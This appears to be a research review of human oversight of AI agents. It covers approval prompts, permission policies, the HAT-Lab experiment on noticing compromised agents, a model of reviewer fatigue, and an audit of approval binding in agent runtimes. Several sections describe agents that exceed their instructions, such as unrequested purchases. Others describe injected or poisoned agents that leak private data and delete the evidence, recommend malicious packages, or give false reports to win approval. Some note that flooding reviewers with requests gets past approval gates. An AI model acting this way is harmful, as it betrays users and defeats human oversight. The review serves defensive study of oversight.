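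Wang and colleagues also rely on industry practice as of April 2026, which is now out of date because Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on July 10th. Their point about facts that only the user knows is stronger, and it fits the errors about consent that Anthropic found in auto mode. They accept that current approval methods overload people, but they don't think this justifies removing approval. They point to browser warnings about unsafe websites, which they say people widely ignored until researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe option automatic. Their evidence that people ignored the early warnings is weak, since the paper they cite for users clicking through over 90% of warnings is a study of alarms in security operations centres.

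They propose several changes to approval:

- Low-risk actions would run automatically, and only risky ones would need a person's approval. In controlled tests, a research system named RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks this way and lost 2% of the agent's usefulness.
- Users would be able to take back permissions easily and would receive a warning when their "always allow" clicks had added up to broad access. Only two of the 21 systems had any way to narrow permissions.
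- A model would look for unclear points in a task before the agent starts and ask the user about them at that stage.
- A model would draft permission rules for the user to edit, and software would enforce them.

In Anthropic's records, users reject plans far more often than they reject individual actions, which gives some indirect support for asking users before the task starts. A developer who asks for a tidier test database could decide then which tables the agent may delete, instead of having to judge each command later.

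The evidence for drafting rules is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' decisions about data access with 85.1% accuracy. That figure means little without the share of requests users approved, since in Claude Code a program that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not built prototypes of their proposals or run user studies on them.

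### Plain requests and standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) later tested one of these ideas by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7 went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each action came with a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved.

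The 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, and here the false-alarm rate is known (5.9%). Plain descriptions may have helped, but more than a third of the actions were unauthorised, which gave people a reason to stay alert, and nobody had to answer more than 18 requests. The study can't separate these effects. Most of the unauthorised actions were unwanted extras, and few would have done serious damage.

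Another 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received fewer requests (10.9 on average) than the people who decided case by case, but after adjustment they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unauthorised activity. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 unauthorised actions they were asked about.

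It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. They may have assumed that their rules had already screened the requests. Part of the difference could also come from recruitment, because Yan added participants to this group after the original random assignment. The result still weakens the assumption that people protect themselves better when they can write rules in ordinary language.

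In the remaining group of 44, a language model reviewed the actions first and passed doubtful ones to a person. It escalated all 7 unauthorised actions, and participants approved 46.1% of them. This combination did not clearly outperform having a person approve every action, though it reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.

Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. In the group that approved each action individually, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the unauthorised actions. A person who approves an extra step may be giving permission for it at that moment, and a guard model can't give that permission.

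Yan had also asked participants beforehand whether they would want the assistant to take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. When the same actions came up during the day, the outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time, both when participants had to approve every action and when the model reviewed actions. Some people may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have approved something they didn't want, but the two cases would look the same in a record of their clicks.

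## Whether people notice that their agent has been compromised: the HAT-Lab experiment

HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), which a research team presented in February 2026, tests whether people notice when an outsider has made their agent act against them. Participants use an agent to do a realistic task on a simulated platform, without knowing that the agent is compromised. In Yan's study, by contrast, the assistant exceeded its instructions without anyone having tampered with it.

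The team recruited 329 people through Prolific and excluded 26 for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving poor answers. Most of the remaining 303 used AI frequently, and 119 worked in IT or another technical job. Each did three of nine tasks in about 40 minutes. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded in 98.9% of the team's trial runs, so nearly every task should have contained a successful attack for participants to notice.

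### Three kinds of trust

The team groups the attacks by what the user takes for granted about the agent's perception, memory and actions. For perception, the user assumes that the agent's sources haven't misled it. For memory, the user assumes that stored information is genuine and stays with the task it belongs to, and for actions, that the agent's tools carry out what the user intended.

| Trust at stake | Task | What went wrong |
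|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | Odd spelling in a letter |
| Perception | Choose a job candidate | Skewed ranking |
| Perception | Write a medical report | Depression score far too high |
| Perception | Assess a candidate's code | Flawed assessment |
| Perception | Answer a question with sources | Invented citations |
| Memory | Find a software package | Malicious package recommended |
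| Memory | Book a health appointment and a flight | Health details added to the flight booking |
| Memory | Handle email | Private data sent to an outsider, and the evidence deleted |
| Action | Compare transport options | A competitor's price inflated |

Only one task concerns actions, so the results can't show which kind of trust people find hardest to question. The team says it assigned sets of three tasks at random, but also that the set with the medical and coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. Differences between tasks may therefore partly reflect who did them.

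Participants reported in a questionnaire whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. The team counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. If the participant could also describe how the attack worked, the team counted the response as an accurate identification. Neither measure shows whether the participant rejected the agent's result.

### What the 8.6% and 2.7% count

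Among participants who saw the weakest of three warnings, a notice at the start of the experiment, 8.6% noticed anything odd and 2.7% could explain it. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as the share of participants who perceived the attacks, and its conclusion gives the second as the share who correctly identified them, but neither figure covers people who saw the other two warnings. One passage also calls the 2.7% a perception rate, which makes the two easy to confuse.

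The figures also appear to be shares of tasks, not of people. The results list 183 participants in this group, who would have done 549 tasks. If they noticed something in 47 of those tasks and identified the attack in 15, the shares would be 8.6% and 2.7%. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%. The other published percentages fit the same pattern.

The result looks less bleak when counted by person. The paper compares 85 participants who perceived an attack with 218 who did not, so 28% noticed something, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. This count includes people who saw the stronger warnings.

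The most important number is the share of people who would have avoided the harm, and it probably lies between the two measures. A participant could reject an inflated price without knowing how the attacker had inflated it, so the 2.7% measure is too strict. The 8.6% measure is too generous because it includes people who were unsure and may include some who had noticed an unrelated oddity.

HAT-Lab also had no group with an untampered agent, so it couldn't show how often people find ordinary output suspicious. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) included such a group. It randomly assigned 233 participants to either a neutral agent or one of two agents designed to manipulate their decisions about money and personal conflicts.

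### Results by task

Participants rated the false medical report as the most serious of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of cases. The team concludes that people know which tasks are risky and still don't act more safely, but the ratings are weak evidence for this. In the team's sample questionnaire, for the cover-letter task, the severity question begins by revealing the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants were rating an attack they had been told about, not how risky the task seemed while they were doing it.

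The order of the questions could also have affected the detection rates. Anyone who filled in this questionnaire before the next task would have learned that the experiment involved manipulation, so people without that hint might notice even less.

### Six patterns of mistaken judgement

The team describes six ways participants went wrong. In "task-focused tunnelling", they concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security. Only 24% of those who received the notice at the start registered it. In "partial verification", they check the first few results and trust the rest. In "vigilance degradation", they gradually check less after good experiences.

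The other three patterns concern the reasons people give for trusting an agent. In "utility override", people worry about security but set the worry aside because the agent is so useful. In "algorithmic adherence", they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe. In "transparency preference", they see a security warning as a sign of a well-made system, so the warning can increase their trust.

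According to the team, these patterns reinforce one another. People find the agent useful and check it less, then trust it more as it keeps succeeding, until they stop judging its work at all. This is plausible, but the evidence is participants' comments from a single short session, which can't show a change that would take weeks or months.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how checking fails. Thirty-six programmers each did six short Python tasks with the help of a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the built-in checks did not catch. The study involved no attacker. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome.

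In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of these the extra step was only a general one, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Programmers produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35 cases, but in 5 of these they didn't recognise what it meant.

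In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, the programmer rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was also a poor guide in HAT-Lab, where participants who had been confident beforehand that they could spot AI errors noticed attacks about as often as the others.

### Whether experts do worse

The HAT-Lab team reports an "expert's paradox", in which professionals notice fewer attacks than other people. The team explains that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent is working properly. The counts below follow from the published percentages and group sizes, with three tasks per person.

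| Warning | All tasks where the participant noticed something | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 47 of 549 (8.6%) | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Reminder with each response | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Alert that interrupts the task | 45 of 180 (25.0%) | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

The professionals did slightly worse than the others whichever warning they saw. Overall, they noticed something in 12.3% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps were larger in the coding tasks. No professional noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the others, and 9.1% of professionals noticed the flawed code assessment, compared with 13.5%. But the 8.1% and 13.5% probably represent only three and five people.

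"Expert" is also a misleading label for most of the tasks. The team defined experts as people with advanced IT or coding expertise, so an IT specialist who read the medical report counted as an expert and a nurse did not. The team acknowledges that the result may not hold for professionals in medicine, finance or recruitment.

The evidence on education is somewhat better. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. This gap is less likely to be due to chance, but its statistical significance is overstated if the test treated each person's three tasks as independent. More educated participants may also have received different tasks because of how the team assigned the medical and coding set.

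Skill had the opposite effect in the programming study. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The studies may differ because knowing Python directly helps people find faults in Python code but doesn't help them much in spotting an inflated taxi fare.

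### The "security mindset"

The team attributes better detection to what it calls a security mindset, a habit of healthy scepticism that leads people to question how an agent works as well as what it produces. It distinguishes this mindset from technical knowledge.

Participants reported what they had mainly relied on to evaluate the agent's output. They noticed something odd in 66 of the 336 tasks (19.6%) where they chose their own judgement, compared with 10.8% of the remaining tasks, a rate derived from the published figures. Participants who said the output matched their expectations poorly, or who trusted it little, were also more than three times as likely to report something odd as those who gave higher ratings.

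But participants answered all these questions after working with the output. Someone who spots an invented citation will trust the answer less and say that it didn't meet expectations. Noticing the attack may therefore have caused the scepticism, at least in part.

Answers given before the tasks avoid this problem but are inconsistent. The 85 people who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the others (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96). But in a separate analysis by task, neither initial trust nor how often people said they double-checked AI output made a difference. The team still treats low trust and high vigilance as part of the mindset.

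Previous knowledge of problems with AI was the factor most consistently associated with noticing an attack. Of the people who noticed one, 81% had previously encountered or heard of such problems, compared with 65% of those who didn't. This may make people sceptical, or it may teach them what an AI error looks like. To find out whether scepticism itself improves detection, researchers would need to run an experiment that encouraged it in a random half of the participants.

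### Which warnings helped

The team set out to give each participant one of the three warnings at random. Some participants saw only the notice at the start. Others saw a small icon and a warning beside every response. The rest saw a dialog box when the agent's output was suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

Both stronger warnings made people more than twice as likely to notice something. The interrupting alert also raised correct identifications from 2.7% to 17.2%. That result is more informative, because people might say they noticed something unusual just because a dialog box had appeared.

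The team describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the paper doesn't explain the change. If some people weren't randomly assigned to the first group, the groups may have differed in more than their warnings.

The results don't establish the team's claim that interruption is essential. The reminder, which didn't interrupt anyone, produced about 70% of the alert's improvement in noticing. People noticed the compromise in 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert, a difference that could be due to chance.

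The team also recommends making warnings quick and easy to verify. With the interrupting alert instead of the notice, detection rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the invented citations. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the transport comparison and from 9.3% to 15% for email. According to the team, this is because a letter or a search result is quick to check, whereas an itinerary or the authenticity of an email takes much more work.

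This makes sense, but only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the tasks differed in many other ways. A better test would keep the task and attack the same and make checking easier for half the participants, for example by showing the original fare beside the agent's figure. The team also recommends showing where information came from, which would make checking easier.

### Why a warning can increase trust

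Participants who saw one of the stronger warnings but still missed the attack often said they now trusted AI systems more. Some explained that the alerts made them feel safer or showed that the system had thoughtful safeguards. This added trust is dangerous because the warnings had not helped them notice the attack.

The team also argues that people welcome useful interruptions, since the group with the alert rated the experience most pleasant. But those high ratings came mainly from participants who missed the attack despite the alert. They rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed the attack.

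Answers about trust can be hard to interpret in such studies. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings added to ChatGPT and Claude through a browser extension, acknowledges that its trust question didn't fully separate trust in the chatbot from confidence in the warnings. HAT-Lab's question about trust in "AI systems" has the same ambiguity. It would be reasonable for users to put more trust in a system that gives reliable warnings, as long as they don't treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

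*Safety Nudges* also cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them. HAT-Lab's three tasks were too few to test this. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a real alert after many false ones.

### More caution, but no test of detection

The team proposes using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" that trains people by letting them experience an attack safely. Its main evidence is that over 90% of users who perceived a risk said they would be more cautious in future. That figure covers only people who noticed an attack and had seen one of the two stronger warnings. Based on the published counts, between 38 and 69 of the 303 participants met both conditions.

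These people needed training least, because they had just caught an attack and were more likely than the others to have had bad experiences with AI. It is also easy to say "yes" to a question about future caution at the end of an experiment about manipulated agents. The team didn't test participants on a new attack afterwards, so nobody knows whether they became better at detecting one.

Halfway through the session, Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden faults that programmers fixed rose from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second, while their average confidence barely changed. Feedback may have helped, but every programmer received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions, and that kind of caution might not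 last outside the laboratory.

Even within the session, the effect of seeing a failure may have faded quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Noticing a bad result and judging a request

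HAT-Lab's detection rates don't predict how often reviewers would approve dangerous requests, and they aren't comparable with the 13.6% of commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers blocked. HAT-Lab's participants had to realise that something was wrong while doing another job, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate knows that a decision is due and can stop the action before it takes effect.

An approval gate could have prevented some of the harm in HAT-Lab. If the email agent had needed permission to send each message, the user could have seen the private data in the reply. A gate would hardly have helped in the transport task. The agent could ask to book a ride and state its price accurately, and the user would agree because the false comparison had already made that ride look like the best choice.

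A compromised agent could likewise report falsely that no other system reads the table `customers_old`, then ask to delete it. Trusted rendering, in which trusted code writes the description the reviewer sees, would ensure that the request showed the right command, but it wouldn't correct the false report that persuaded the reviewer to approve the deletion.

A finished result can be easier to judge because the user can compare it with the original source. For example, anyone who adds up the answers on the depression questionnaire will find that the agent's score is wrong. In the email task, however, the private data has already leaked by the time the user sees the result.

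Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the results afterwards. Watching an agent can help people catch deception that a single request wouldn't reveal. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, participants fell for the designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed steps because the screen changed too quickly.

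## How many requests a reviewer can handle: a model of approval fatigue

Each time a guard escalates an action, the reviewer gets a chance to stop it but has less attention left for later requests. After enough requests, approving becomes a reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it grows with the number of agents and can exist long before anything visibly fails. A guard that escalates 500 actions a day may therefore protect its user less well than one that escalates 5.

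*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled approval fatigue to find out how many actions a guard should escalate. The guard was working software that used a language model, but the study used a formula in place of a human reviewer.

### Scores, thresholds and costs

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fifty-four of the 125 are ambiguous (installing a software package, for example), and 12 look alarming but are harmless.

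The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and Anthropic's model Haiku scores the rest. The guard allows any action that scores below a threshold and escalates the others, so a threshold of 0 escalates everything. To compare thresholds, Turan gave each outcome a penalty.

| Correct label | Guard allows the action | Guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
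| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, Haiku's best policy was to escalate everything, for a total of 73 points (42 for the safe actions and 31 for those to block). Allowing all 42 safe actions would reduce the total by 42, but allowing just one action from the "block" group would add 49, more than cancelling the reduction. Haiku caught every dangerous action only when it also escalated nearly every safe one. Sonnet, a stronger model, did slightly better and could allow the few actions that scored below 10.

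Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio is a choice and that a lower one would favour escalating less. The mix of actions matters just as much. Two-thirds of the actions in this set (83 of 125) are dangerous, meaning they need approval or should be blocked. Another agent might propose 1,000 safe actions and 10 that should be blocked, with a guard that misses 2 of the 10 and raises 50 false alarms. Under the same cost table, the guard's decisions would total 158 points, compared with 1,010 for escalating everything, which would strongly favour letting most actions run.

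The table is also based on the assumption that escalation removes the danger. An action that should be blocked gets a 1-point penalty once it reaches the reviewer, even if the reviewer is too tired to read the request.

### Disagreement about what is risky

The labels are one person's judgments. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had three "personas" label the same actions: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on strict compliance. All three were language models playing a role. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

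kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.52 is moderate. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority view matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

The personas' roles gave them different attitudes to risk, so they were bound to disagree somewhat. Their score therefore doesn't measure how much real reviewers would disagree. Trained people often agree more when they judge whether an action is harmful. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts with shared guidelines and training reached a kappa of 0.82 when they marked the harmful steps in agents' work. Two experts reached 0.748 when they judged the behaviour of phone-use agents for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026). In *AURA-Eval* (2026), all three human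 annotators agreed on whether an action was safe in 70 of 84 cases, though the team removed scenarios from its benchmark if the user's request was unclear.

People seem to agree less on whether an agent should check with the user first. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators chose among four responses, including acting, asking and refusing, in 156 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.44 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, and rose to 0.54 when the only choice was between acting and not acting. The 0.52 from the personas is therefore plausible for this kind of question, even though it didn't come from people.

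Two developers might agree that deleting the table `customers_old` destroys data but disagree about whether the agent needs permission. Such disagreements affect a guard's score, because the penalty for allowing the deletion is 5 if a developer labels it "needs approval" and 50 if they label it "block".

### A reviewer who tires

Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who gets tired. Reliability, *r*, is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. Load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and capacity is the number the reviewer can handle before reliability starts to fall:

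*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Each further request lowers reliability by 0.02 until it reaches 0.2 at the 65th request, where it stays. At the 45th request, for example, reliability is 1 − (20 × 0.02) = 0.6. If the deletion of `customers_old` were an unwanted action, this reviewer would always refuse it if it came as the 10th request, but would approve it four times out of five if it came as the 65th.

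For each threshold, Turan calculated the share of dangerous actions that would run, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
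| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions run if the guard escalates all 125 actions, and about 35 run if it escalates 80. The guard wrongly allows some of the 45 actions it doesn't escalate, but the reviewer sees more of the dangerous ones while still alert. When the guard escalates everything, 60 requests arrive after the reviewer's reliability has reached its minimum.

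Turan calls this pattern an inverted U, because safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases. The order of the actions also seems to affect the figures. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the formula predicts that about 52% of them would run under full escalation instead of 57%.

These results are high partly because the guard in the model can only allow an action or escalate it. The guard in *Headroom*, Turan's online demonstration of the software, can also block actions. If the guard in the model could block the most obviously dangerous actions, a tired reviewer couldn't approve them, and they wouldn't take up any of the reviewer's attention.

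### When another request does more harm than good

The formula also gives the average number of dangerous actions a reviewer will miss because of one extra request. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 will receive well over 65 requests in a session, and the guard adds one more near the start. Every later request moves back one place, so the reviewer becomes 2 percentage points less reliable on 40 of them. If 14% of the requests are dangerous, the reviewer misses 40 × 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.11 more dangerous actions on average. The extra request is therefore worth making only if its action has more than an 11% chance of being dangerous.

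If the session ends before the 25th request, the extra request does no harm, so overload is a bigger risk for products that make more requests per session. When Kodathala and colleagues tested their approval designs on harmless tasks with simulated approvers, the designs averaged 0.75 requests per task. At that rate, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could supervise about 33 tasks before getting tired. If an agent asks dozens of questions in a single task, the reviewer could tire before the first task ends.

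Kodathala and colleagues also simulated fatigue, with each request during a ten-task session making the next approval more likely. The ranking of their approval policies changed with how strong they assumed the fatigue to be. They concluded that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

Selective escalation has some support from outside these simulations. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a 2025 study found that targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

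An attacker can exploit an overloaded reviewer. Escalating fewer routine actions makes this harder because the reviewer has more attention left for dangerous ones. In Turan's set, a threshold of 10 escalates 88% of the safe actions and a threshold of 35 escalates 26%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests would reach it after about 28 routine actions at the lower threshold and about 96 at the higher one. Turan says the higher threshold roughly doubles the room before overload, but these numbers imply that it more than triples it.

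The higher threshold only delays the failure, since reliability still falls to 0.2 after about 250 routine actions. The calculation also assumes that the guard escalates the dangerous action, which becomes less certain as the threshold rises.

### Earlier models of tired and busy experts

Turan takes these ideas from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a human expert. Most of this research assumes that the expert is equally accurate all day.

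Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, presented FALCON, a system that drops this assumption. Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again towards a minimum. FALCON assigns each case based on the case itself and the expert's workload, which is a count of the cases the expert has handled. It can therefore send a hard case to a fresh expert but let the AI decide a similar one later. The researchers trained it by rewarding correct answers and set upper and lower limits on the expert's share of the cases.

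FALCON classified images from four collections, including photographs of everyday objects and samples of colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over different ways of dividing the work, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. In a further test on one collection, where the methods trained on a single pattern of fatigue, knowing the workload helped more when fatigue was severe. FALCON led by 5.0 points if the expert tired quickly and by 0.8 points if the expert hardly tired.

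Turan's guard is simpler and keeps its threshold at 35 throughout the session, although Turan calls the threshold "load-aware". A guard that worked like FALCON would count the requests and become more selective as they accumulated. For dangerous commands, it would also need a safe alternative to asking, such as blocking the action until the reviewer has had a break.

The unequal costs and the idea of limited capacity come from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). The paper's system, DeCCaF, divides suspicious bank-account applications among fraud analysts. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch to get the best expected result without giving any analyst more than a fixed number of applications.

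In DeCCaF, capacity is a hard limit, and an analyst is as accurate on the last case as on the first. In Turan's model, the guard can send the reviewer more requests than the reviewer can handle, but the reviewer then starts to make mistakes.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts and artificial applications based on real ones. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the benefit depended on the costs they assigned to those errors. In one setting, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, DeCCaF did no better than distributing the cases at random.

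### Comparing the model with real reviewers

The inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers start out perfect and then decline steeply. Turan acknowledges this, calls the assumption of a perfect fresh reviewer optimistic, and proposes a study to measure the fatigue curve in people. Some existing data already allow a rough comparison.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions or cancers found when fresh | When tired |
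|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula | 100% | 20% |
| Anthropic's testers | About 17% | About 5% |
| Radiologists, cited by Zhang and colleagues | 78% | 66% |

The testers' rate fell by about 70% in relative terms, close to the formula's 80%, but it started far lower. If the formula's curve kept its shape but fell from 17% to 5%, about 90% of the dangerous actions in Turan's set would get through at the best escalation rate for a capacity of 25. Escalating everything would let through only one or two percentage points more, compared with 15 points more in the original model. Selective escalation would still be the best policy, but it would make little difference because the reviewer would miss most of the dangerous actions either way.

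The radiologists' results suggest the opposite policy. Their detection rate fell much more slowly over 100 mammograms than it does in the formula. If a reviewer's detection rate fell steadily at this pace, escalating all 125 actions would let about 29% of the dangerous ones run. Escalating only 80 would be worse, because the guard's mistakes would outweigh the small gain in the reviewer's attention. Zhang and colleagues used these results to check FALCON, but the expert in that check was a simulation that followed the radiologists' curve.

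Neither the testers nor the radiologists are a good substitute for developers who approve an agent's actions. The testers' two percentages come from different people, and the radiologists were specialists whose main task was to find something wrong. Still, the comparison shows that the best escalation rate depends on how steeply reviewers' performance falls as they handle more requests, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

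People also approve unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would refuse every dangerous action among 18 requests, but people in Yan's study who received 18 requests approved about 40% of the unauthorised actions. Having an AI model screen the actions first cut the number of requests to 10 but did not make people refuse more, at least in such a short session.

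The formula counts every request as equally tiring, whether it is a simple file search or a long database script. It also leaves out time pressure, which Salerno and colleagues found was one reason practitioners stopped reviewing requests. In this model, the reviewer never recovers during the session, even after a break.

All of Turan's results come from the same 125 actions. Scoring them three times gave nearly identical results, which shows that the guard is consistent. A different set of actions might still produce a different curve, especially if only a small share of them were dangerous, as is likely in ordinary work.

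The model also assumes that an overloaded reviewer keeps answering requests, but some users turn them off. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, 80 of which involved actions that ran with automatic approval. They say users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. In Turan's model, the reviewer's reliability never falls below 0.2, but a user who has turned off approval requests has no chance to refuse a dangerous action.

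## Making sure that what was approved is what runs

Even a reviewer who never tires can approve one action and have another run, because the agent may describe the action wrongly or the command may change after the reviewer approves it. Kodathala and colleagues propose a test to rule this out. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

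Their definition of the agent covers everything a compromised agent could control, including its tools, the computer it runs on and every channel it can write to. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat fails the test because the agent, or anyone else with access to the chat, could have typed it. Moving approval to a button on the user's phone fixes that problem. But if the agent writes the text above the button, the user is approving the agent's description, which may not match the action.

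### The lesson from payment codes

Banks have faced similar problems. Many ask for a password and a one-time code, expecting that a thief who steals one won't have the other. This protection fails if the customer types both into the same fake website. And if the code isn't tied to a particular payment, the thief can use it to approve a different payment.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers both weaknesses. Payment providers must ensure that a breach of one authentication element, such as the password, doesn't compromise the others. For remote payments, they must tell the customer the amount and the payee and tie the authentication code to both, so that a change to either makes the code invalid. They may accept each code only once.

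An agent's action usually has more parts than a payment. An email, for example, has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and a harmful change could be in any of them. Kodathala and colleagues therefore want an approval to commit to every argument of the tool call.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues break their test down into seven properties.

| Property | Meaning | What can happen without it |
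|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge or give the approval | The agent approves its own action |
| Effect binding | The approval is valid only for the exact action approved | A different action runs |
| Single use | The approval expires and permits at most one execution | An approved payment runs twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code writes the request from the action itself, apart from a box marked as the agent's own words, and different actions look different | The reviewer approves a false or incomplete description |
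| Verifiable record | An outsider can check that the user's device signed this action | Nobody can prove later what the device approved |
| Limited allow rules | A saved rule covers only actions that match what the user approved, except in fields the user left open within a limit | A rule for one recipient covers another |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get an approval by sending many requests | The reviewer eventually approves one |

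Whether an approval is independent of the agent depends on where the approval comes from, whatever technology is used. A fingerprint reader or security key gives no independence if the agent's own computer controls it.

### What ten runtimes guarantee

Kodathala and colleagues checked ten agent runtimes for these properties. They ran nine of them with a simple program in place of the language model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's choices. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they only read the code. The nine include toolkits from OpenAI and Google and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They didn't audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

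The team could measure three of the properties by experiment. One of the nine runtimes, smolagents, has no approval mechanism, and some tests didn't apply to other runtimes.

| Property | Runtimes measured | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect binding | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Single use | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Flood resistance | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

OpenAI's kit is one of the three that passed on effect binding. It ties an approval to the arguments of the call and rejects a resumed run if they differ, so a developer who approves a deletion and resumes the run hours later gets the deletion they approved. In the four that failed, the action could change between approval and execution, though the team rates one of these gaps as minor. Other researchers have found the same problem in released products.

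In the five runtimes that only partly enforced single use of approvals, an approved action could run again if the run returned to an earlier saved state. This could also happen without an attacker, for example when an application recovers from a crash. None of the seven runtimes measured for flood resistance limited the number of approval requests, and in five of them a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals.

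The audit covers what a developer gets by default. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. Their verdicts on trusted rendering and verifiable records come from reading code and documentation, so they are less certain than the measured results.

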